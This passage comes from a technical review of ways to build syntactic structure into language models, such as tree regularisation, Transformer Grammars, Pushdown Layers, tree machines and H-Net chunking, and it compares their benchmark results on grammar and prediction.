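The loss is log(e^right + e^wrong) − right, which falls as the right split's score increases relative to the wrong split's. The table shows three possible sets of vectors.

| very | small | elephant | Right split | Wrong split | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 | 0.69 |
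| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.31 |
| (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.31 |

In the first row, the vectors don't favour either split. Putting "very" and "small" together in the second row lowers the loss, but putting "very" with "elephant" in the third row lowers it by the same amount. In a longer text, the neighbouring words also affect the scores. Even so, the loss rewards a geometric pattern from which a procedure can recover the tree, and doesn't measure whether the vectors capture the meaning of "very small".

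Nandi and colleagues trained a 16-layer model on 42 million tokens of news text that a parser had already analysed. They applied the extra loss to two of the eight heads at layer 12, once every ten training steps. This added about 25% to the training time, not counting the parsing. As a control, they trained another model with randomly generated trees. The table shows accuracy on BLiMP, which tests whether models assign higher probability to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones, and SyntaxGym, which tests whether sentence structure affects the probability a model assigns to certain words.

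| Training | BLiMP | SyntaxGym |
|---|---|---|
| Next word only | 72.2 | 71.9 |
| With parse trees | 74.8 | 80.0 |
| With random trees | 73.4 | 71.8 |

The tree-trained model did better on SyntaxGym with half the data than the ordinary model did with all of it. It also predicted text from the Penn Treebank better, with a perplexity of 44.6 versus 49.1, but did slightly worse on text from the source it was trained on.

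The loss changed where tree structure appears. Trees recovered from the two heads at layer 12 matched the parser's with an F1 score of 95.2 out of 100. Nandi and colleagues found that the match for the same heads in other layers was close to random at layer 1, rose steadily to layer 12 and fell back to near random by layer 16. Constituents and other spans had almost the same average independence in the ordinary model (0.66 and 0.65), but differed more after tree training (1.29 and 0.98). The ordinary model may still contain trees in another form, like those Hewitt and Manning found in BERT with a probe.

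The random-tree control is good evidence that correct parse information caused the gain on SyntaxGym. On BLiMP, random trees produced 1.2 points of the 2.6-point gain, so some of that gain has another cause. The control doesn't show that the two heads at layer 12 are responsible, because the extra loss also changes the layers below them, which could help the model in other ways. Ablating the two heads in the trained model would test whether they are responsible.

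The benefits were smaller for a model that had already learned from a large amount of text. When Nandi and colleagues continued training a 1.3-billion-parameter version of Llama, the tree loss added 1.2 points on BLiMP and 1.6 on SyntaxGym. The tree loss can also make next-word prediction worse when the parsed text differs from the rest of the training data. In a model that learned next-word prediction from Wikipedia and trees from news, SyntaxGym accuracy rose by 4.3 points, but perplexity on the Penn Treebank got 24% worse.

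Nandi and colleagues ran an experiment that depends more on meaning. They fine-tuned the Llama model to judge whether one sentence implies another, then tested it on negated sentences such as "The man does not own a mammal", which implies that he does not own a dog. Accuracy was 1.9% after ordinary fine-tuning and 43.5% after fine-tuning with the tree loss. Before any fine-tuning it was 50.3%, about what guessing between the two possible answers would give. The tree loss seems to have kept the model from relying on a bad shortcut, but there is little sign that the model learned how negation works.

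### Whether better syntax carries over

Tree regularisation had its most striking success on artificial sentences. Small models had to turn statements into questions, for example by moving "does" rather than "doesn't" to the front of "my raven that doesn't sleep does change". Tree regularisation raised their average accuracy from 42.1% to 99.6%.

Results on more natural text are less encouraging. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) trained models on amounts of text similar to what children hear and tested three built-in biases, including one that aligns attention with parse trees. The biases substantially improved grammar in general, but did not consistently help with four kinds of construction that children learn from little direct evidence, including question formation. This is a reason to doubt that near-perfect scores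 on artificial questions would carry over to natural text, although it is not a failed replication of tree regularisation, since the methods differ.

Practice with abstract structure may not be enough either. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports that training on strings of matched brackets before ordinary text left grammar scores about the same. In one comparison, the average fell from 79.6 to 79.0.

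*A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of a related objective. The models predict labelled brackets along with the words, as in "(S Cats (VP chase mice VP) S)", and can do so with ordinary attention. At 500 million parameters, adding the brackets raised BLiMP accuracy from 72.31 to 82.76.

The brackets make a text about 2.4 times as long, which gives the model more computation per word. To control for this, Wang and colleagues trained other models with meaningless pause tokens between the words. At 1 billion parameters and about 100 billion training tokens, the best bracket model was still better at grammar than the control, but their average scores on 11 other tasks were similar.

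Correct structure, rather than extra computation, explains the gains in grammar. In smaller models, shuffling the brackets lowered BLiMP accuracy from 80.95 to 67.77, and *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models* (2025) found that trees that always branch in the same direction worked much worse than real ones. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that correct structure does little for other tasks as models grow, though even their largest models are small by current standards.

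### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) rewarded locality instead of any linguistic structure. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained.

Limiting the number of connections gives the axes of the residual stream a meaning that they lack in an ordinary model. Suppose a neuron reads only the first number in the stream, with weights (1, 0). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the weights become (0.71, 0.71), and the neuron needs two connections instead of one. The limit therefore discourages the model from spreading a concept over many numbers.

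Gao and colleagues trained sparse models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could reach a target score with everything else frozen at its average value. Ablating just the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. They were also about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well, so sparse training made the computation more localised in neurons and connections.

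The training did not make the models better at the tasks. The task most like handling constituents was closing nested lists, where brackets contain other brackets much as phrases contain other phrases. The model detects opening brackets, averages the signal over all the preceding tokens, and treats a high average as a sign of nesting. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 100 give 0.02, so the model can mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues predicted this error from the circuit and confirmed it in the full model. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same kind of error, so a compact circuit can be as unreliable as a distributed one.

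Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues have struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They see sparse models mainly as a research tool. In early experiments, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned mappings between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped that change onto the ordinary model, the ordinary model's prediction also shifted.

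A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), finds that many of the remaining weights have a recognisable function on their own, far more than in ordinary models. It includes a sparse and an ordinary model trained on simple stories. Researchers could use such a pair to check whether sparse training also makes adjective-noun composition more local, which they cannot do with the Python tasks.

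## Architectures with constituents or roles built in

Researchers can also build structure into the network instead of rewarding it during training. Some designs make a transformer track a sentence's parse, some operate directly on role-filler vectors, and others merge tokens into larger units inside the network. The largest gains are in small models and on artificial tasks, and the design with the best results above a billion parameters uses no parse trees.

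### Transformer Grammars

In *Transformer Grammars*, Sartran, Barrett and colleagues (2022) made a transformer's attention follow the parse. The model predicts labelled brackets along with the words, as Wang and colleagues' models do. "The small elephant sleeps" becomes

(S (NP the small elephant NP) NP) (VP sleeps VP) VP) S) S)

where S stands for sentence, NP for noun phrase and VP for verb phrase. Each closing bracket appears twice because closing a phrase takes two steps. At the first NP), the model can attend only to the parts of that phrase, and it combines them into one vector. At the second, it attends to a stack, which holds finished phrases and whatever is still open, and predicts what comes next. After that, no later position can attend to the words inside the finished phrase.

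| Position | What it can attend to |
|---|---|
| elephant | (S, (NP, the, small, elephant |
| first NP) | (NP, the, small, elephant, itself |
| second NP) | (S, first NP) |
| sleeps | (S, first NP), (VP, itself |

Here, everything "sleeps" receives about the elephant has to pass through the first `NP)` token, whereas in an ordinary transformer "sleeps" could draw on "small" and "elephant" directly. The phrase's meaning is therefore localised at one token position by design, although it may still be spread over many layers and directions.

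Sartran and colleagues compared this design with two ordinary transformers of the same size, 252 million parameters. They trained 100 copies of each model on about 40 million words of newspaper text. Lower perplexity is better, and the figures for the two models with brackets are upper bounds.

| Model | SyntaxGym | Perplexity, single sentences | Perplexity, whole documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 69.5 | 31.2 | 23.1 |
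| Brackets, ordinary attention | 80.2 | 29.8 | 22.1 |
| Transformer Grammar | 82.5 | 30.3 | 26.3 |

The Transformer Grammar even beat Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that scored 79.7 on SyntaxGym. But most of the gain over the words-only model came from the brackets, since the restricted attention added only 2.3 points. On whole documents, the restriction made predictions clearly worse. The Transformer Grammar fell furthest behind the ordinary bracket model on rare words and on words that had appeared in an earlier sentence. An ordinary transformer can attend to an unusual name in an earlier sentence and repeat it, whereas a Transformer Grammar has only a vector for that whole sentence.

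A Transformer Grammar learns to work with merged phrases from the start of training, yet it still does worse when it loses access to the separate words. Therefore, if pooling a constituent makes a model perform worse, this does not necessarily mean that the model has not yet assembled the phrase.

*A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models* compares eight pairs of designs that differ only in whether later positions can still see the parts of a finished phrase. Restoring access to the parts lowered perplexity in all eight pairs. In the pair closest to Transformer Grammars, perplexity fell from 22.30 to 18.11, and the score for summarising news articles rose from 18.07 to 20.81. A model with brackets and ordinary attention did just as well at summarising, scoring 20.88. However, hiding the parts improved SyntaxGym scores in the designs that split every phrase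 in two, so the restriction can help with grammar.

Wang and colleagues found much the same at 500 million parameters. With the same doubled brackets, ordinary attention scored 23.59 on summaries and restricted attention 20.67, but their BLiMP scores differed by less than half a point. Using ordinary attention in half of the heads and restricted attention in the other half produced the best predictions of whole documents, but slightly worse summaries than ordinary attention alone. Wang and colleagues suggest that closing brackets may act as summary points for phrases even when the attention pattern doesn't force them to, though they did not test this.

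### Pushdown Layers

A softer approach leaves every word visible and gives the attention heads information about how deeply each word is nested. *Pushdown Layers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) added a record of these depths that the model updates after each word. A word has depth 0 until it joins a phrase, and its depth rises by one each time that phrase becomes part of a larger one. The table shows the record for "The elephant is small".

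| After reading | The | elephant | is | small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | | | |
| elephant | 1 | 1 | | |
| is | 1 | 1 | 0 | |
| small | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

When the model predicts "small", it also selects where to attach the word, in this case to "The elephant". This attachment first joins "is" and "small" into a phrase and then joins that phrase to "The elephant", so all four words end up at depth 2.

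The layer learns a vector for each depth and adds it to the vector of a word at that depth before computing the word's attention key. This can raise or lower the word's attention score. Lowering the score by 2 cuts the word's weight relative to the other words by a factor of about seven. The model can thus learn to give little weight to words inside a finished phrase, but it can still use them when they are needed. In sentences such as "The author that hurt the senators is", the model gave less attention to "senators" than an ordinary transformer did, and it chose the right verb form more often.

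In 16-layer models trained on the same newspaper text, Pushdown Layers raised accuracy from 69.5 to 82.3 on SyntaxGym and from 70.1 to 75.6 on BLiMP. Perplexity barely changed, from 20.1 to 19.9. On Wikipedia text, a model with Pushdown Layers trained on 10 million tokens handled syntax as well as an ordinary model trained on about 40 million. The benefits outside grammar were small. When Murty and colleagues added the layers to GPT-2 medium and fine-tuned it on four classification tasks, three improved, by less than one point each.

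Pushdown models also learn from a parser's output, which may account for part of these gains. In an experiment with nested brackets, Murty and colleagues controlled for this by training the ordinary model to predict attachments too. The Pushdown model still closed deeply nested brackets correctly 68.3% of the time, compared with 40.6% for the ordinary model. They don't describe a similar control for English.

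Wang and colleagues reimplemented Pushdown Layers at 100 million parameters and confirmed that they improve grammar, with the BLiMP score rising from 70.77 to 76.76. But adding brackets to the text helped more. Their Pushdown model predicted documents much worse than the words-only model, with a perplexity of 19.3 against 15.4, so the claim that the layers do not harm prediction was not true in this setting.

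Later designs differ in where their structure comes from. Wang and colleagues mention one that learns its own trees during training and another, GiLT (2026), that guides attention using links between words instead of nested phrases.

### Moving subtrees with matrices

Transformer Grammars and Pushdown Layers still use ordinary attention and MLPs to combine constituents. *Differentiable Tree Operations Promote Compositional Generalization* (Soulos, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduces the Differentiable Tree Machine, which has three tree operations built in: taking the left subtree, taking the right subtree, and joining two trees under a new top node. It stores each tree as a tensor product representation, with positions in the tree as roles and words as fillers.

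All three are linear. Suppose a tree has only three positions and each word is a single number, with and = 5, cats = 2 and dogs = 7. The tree for "cats and dogs" is then (5, 2, 7), listing the top, left and right positions. To take the right subtree, we need a matrix that moves the third number to the first place and erases the rest:

| | from top | from left | from right |
|---|---|---|---|
| to top | 0 | 0 | 1 |
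| to left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| to right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This turns (5, 2, 7) into (7, 0, 0), a tree containing only "dogs". Taking the left subtree gives (2, 0, 0). Joining the two in the opposite order puts 7 on the left and 2 on the right, and adding "and" at the top gives (5, 7, 2), or "dogs and cats". The matrices act only on positions, so the same steps would swap any two words or, in a larger tree, whole phrases.

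The machine has to learn which operation to apply and to which trees. At each step, a transformer layer assigns weights to the three operations and to the trees in memory, and the output is a weighted blend of the results. Blending lets training adjust the choices gradually. By the end of training, nearly all the weight falls on one operation and one tree, so a researcher can read the machine's steps as a program. When Soulos and colleagues forced the machine to make all-or-nothing choices during training, it failed almost completely.

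They tested it on artificial tasks such as converting the tree of an English sentence into a logical form. On three of the four tasks, the machine scored 100% both on adjectives missing from the training data and on new structures with longer strings of adjectives. An ordinary transformer scored 0% on both. On the fourth task, which required extracting part of a tree, the machine scored 93% to 94% on these tests and the transformer scored 66% to 68%.

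The ordinary transformer's zero accuracy on unseen adjectives is not very surprising, because it has to score every word it could output and training does not teach it to raise the score of a word that never appears. The tree machine can move an unfamiliar word's vector to a new position without having learned anything about the word.

When Soulos and colleagues let the machine learn its matrices instead of fixing them in advance, accuracy stayed at 99% on unseen words but fell to 35% on new structures. Two other networks that also took trees as input never exceeded 19% on new structures in the three language tasks. To handle new structures, the machine therefore needed operations that treat every subtree alike, as well as trees as input.

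The original machine reserves space for every position a tree could have, so its memory use grows quickly with depth. *Compositional Generalization Across Distributional Shifts with Sparse Tree Operations* (Soulos, Conklin and colleagues, 2024) introduces a version that stores only the filled positions and gives each a numbered address. The top is 1 and its children are 2 and 3. All the addresses in the left subtree are even, so the machine can extract it by keeping the even addresses and halving them, which turns 2, 4 and 6 into 1, 2 and 3. Together with a more compact way of summarising trees, this cut the model from 72 million parameters to about 1 million.

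The sparse version can also take ordinary sequences as input and produce them as output. The table compares it with a transformer on the SCAN commands and on GeoQuery, where models turn human-written questions about geography into database queries. Each figure is the best of five runs.

| Test | Sparse tree machine | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, unseen words | 99% | 0% |
| SCAN, longer sequences | 75% | 7% |
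| SCAN, very different combinations of familiar words | 3% | 2% |
| GeoQuery, ordinary test questions | 73% | 88% |
| GeoQuery, new sentence patterns | 20% | 79% |

The result on longer sequences depended on a parser written for SCAN's outputs, and without it accuracy was 6%. On GeoQuery's human-written questions, the tree machine did worse than the transformer, though the dataset has only about 500 training examples and neither model did well on every test. Built-in operations help when a task consists of rearranging trees, but much of ordinary language does not fit that description.

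Like the role-filler formula, the joining operation leaves out any meaning that depends on two words together, such as the size of a small elephant.

### More layers or repeated layers

Composing nested phrases takes several steps, and a network needs enough layers to carry them out. In "the tail of the small elephant", "small" contributes first to "the small elephant", then to "of the small elephant", and then to the whole phrase. Sartran and colleagues point out that in a Transformer Grammar, a word nested d levels deep needs at least d layers to affect the vector for the outermost phrase.

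A looped transformer runs the same layers repeatedly, which gives it more steps without more weights. In comparisons by Soulos and colleagues, it helped a little with structure. Accuracy rose from 7% to 19% on longer SCAN sequences and from 0% to 12% on new tree structures, but there was no real difference on GeoQuery. This model also encodes word positions differently from the ordinary transformer, so the gain may not all come from looping.

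### Learned chunking

Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, built a network that learns how to group its input. Their H-Net has no tokeniser and reads bytes, each of which holds one letter of English text. It works in five steps:

1. A small encoder computes a vector for each byte.
2. A router decides where new chunks begin.
3. The network passes on only the vectors at those boundaries.
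4. A large main network, usually a transformer, processes this shorter sequence.
5. The network copies each result back to the bytes up to the next boundary, adds the encoder's original vectors, and uses a small decoder to predict the next byte.

The router compares each byte's vector with the one before it. It multiplies the two by learned matrices to get q and k, and computes

p = ½ (1 − cosine(q, k)).

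If q and k point the same way, p is 0. If they are perpendicular, p is 0.5, and if they point in opposite directions, p is 1. A new chunk begins wherever p is at least 0.5.

Training can't gradually adjust a yes-or-no decision, so H-Net blends uncertain chunks with what came before. When p = 0.5, the result is half the chunk's own result and half the previous blend, while a chunk with p = 1 isn't blended at all. An added loss term keeps the number of chunks near a target, such as one for every six bytes, but the network isn't given labels for where words or phrases begin.

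With one level of chunking, H-Net places most boundaries at spaces. The encoder reads from left to right, so the vector at a space can represent the whole word that has just ended. Keeping that vector is therefore much like last-token pooling, but H-Net trains the encoder to put the right information in it. A second level produced some larger chunks, including "the backbone" and "such as".

The table shows average accuracy on seven tasks. Hwang and colleagues matched the models in each column for training data and approximately for computation, but not for parameters. In the smaller comparison, the ordinary transformer had 760 million parameters and the two-level H-Net had 870 million. In the larger one, they had 1.3 billion and 1.6 billion.

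| Model | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with a tokeniser | 53.3 | 55.5 |
| Transformer on bytes, no chunks | 44.1 | not tested |
| H-Net, a chunk every six bytes | 51.6 | not tested |
| H-Net, chunks at spaces | 53.4 | 57.1 |
| H-Net, learned chunks | 53.6 | 56.2 |
| H-Net, two levels of learned chunks | 55.5 | 58.2 |

One level of learned chunks was no better than splitting at spaces, and slightly worse in the larger comparison. Adding a second level gave a clear improvement. Learned chunks also have an advantage in languages without spaces. On a Chinese test of which noun a pronoun refers to, the two-level H-Net scored 66.3%, compared with 62.9% for the version that splits at spaces and similar characters and 59.9% for the transformer.

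The row with a chunk every six bytes is the most useful for interpreting the pooling experiments. These chunks cut through words at arbitrary points, yet the model came within two points of the ordinary transformer. Phrase pooling in the early layers of Qwen2.5-3B lowered its score by about 90 points. The two results come from different tests, and the models were also trained differently. H-Net was trained with merged vectors from the start and could still use the separate ones in its decoder, while Qwen had never been trained on merged vectors. A collapse under pooling therefore does not show that merging is harmful. It also does not show that models need merging, because an ordinary transformer does well with no built-in merging beyond its tokeniser.

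Other byte-level models choose their chunks, often called patches, in simpler ways. SpaceByte starts a new patch at spaces and similar characters, and the Byte Latent Transformer decides where to start one by estimating how hard the next byte is to predict. Work from 2026 mostly refines learned chunking. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) builds on H-Net to convert existing models into byte-level ones, and *Dynamic Multi-Byte Prediction With Hierarchical Language Models* (2026) extends a similar design to predict several bytes at once.

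*SOMBRERO* (2026) measures how hard the bytes at chunk boundaries are to predict. This measure suggests that a good boundary may be a place where the model needs more computation, since each new chunk gives the model another pass through its main network. The first level of the two-level H-Net fits this description, and its chunks need not be constituents. It often starts a new chunk within the first few letters of a word, after which the remaining letters are easy to guess.

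### The case for leaving structure to training

Built-in structure can reduce the training data a model needs, as it did for Pushdown Layers on Wikipedia, and can make a model generalise almost perfectly when the task matches the built-in operations. It can also make a model easier to interpret. A researcher can inspect the depths in a Pushdown model, the steps of a tree machine or the boundaries in H-Net. In a Transformer Grammar, they know which position holds the vector for "the small elephant", but still need probes and patching to determine what the vector encodes about the elephant's size.

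However, McCoy and colleagues found that ordinary transformers develop role-filler codes during training, so building in such a code may supply something that training would have produced anyway.

Parse trees can also be wrong, and many languages lack a good parser. Sartran and colleagues trained models on trees that always branched to the left. The Transformer Grammar's SyntaxGym score fell from 82.5 to 57.2, well below the 69.5 of the model with no trees. Its document perplexity rose from 26.9 to 41.3, while that of the bracket model with ordinary attention rose only from 22.3 to 25.2. Real parsers make far fewer mistakes, but the comparison shows that bad trees do more damage when the architecture enforces them.

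Brackets also add computation by making the text longer, and restricted attention cannot use some of the fastest software for running transformers. In one comparison in *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models*, the design closest to Transformer Grammars took about twice as long to process sentences as the bracket model with ordinary attention.

The benefits of parse trees seem to shrink with scale, so scaling up probably doesn't make up for these drawbacks. Wang and colleagues gained about 10 points on BLiMP from brackets at 500 million parameters, but the gain shrank to 2.1 points at 1 billion parameters with over 100 times as much text. Model size and data changed together, so we can't tell which mattered more, but the larger ordinary model had evidently learned most of this grammar without brackets. Outside grammar, pause tokens helped about as much as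 brackets.

Wang and colleagues did not test restricted attention or Pushdown Layers at 1 billion parameters, and the tree machines have succeeded only on small, specialised tasks. H-Net kept its advantage at 1.3 to 1.6 billion parameters, which is still small by current standards. Its two-level version began to predict text better than the ordinary transformer after 30 billion bytes of training, and its lead then grew. Most of H-Net's chunks are words or parts of words, so its success is better evidence for learning to group letters than for building in the composition of phrases.
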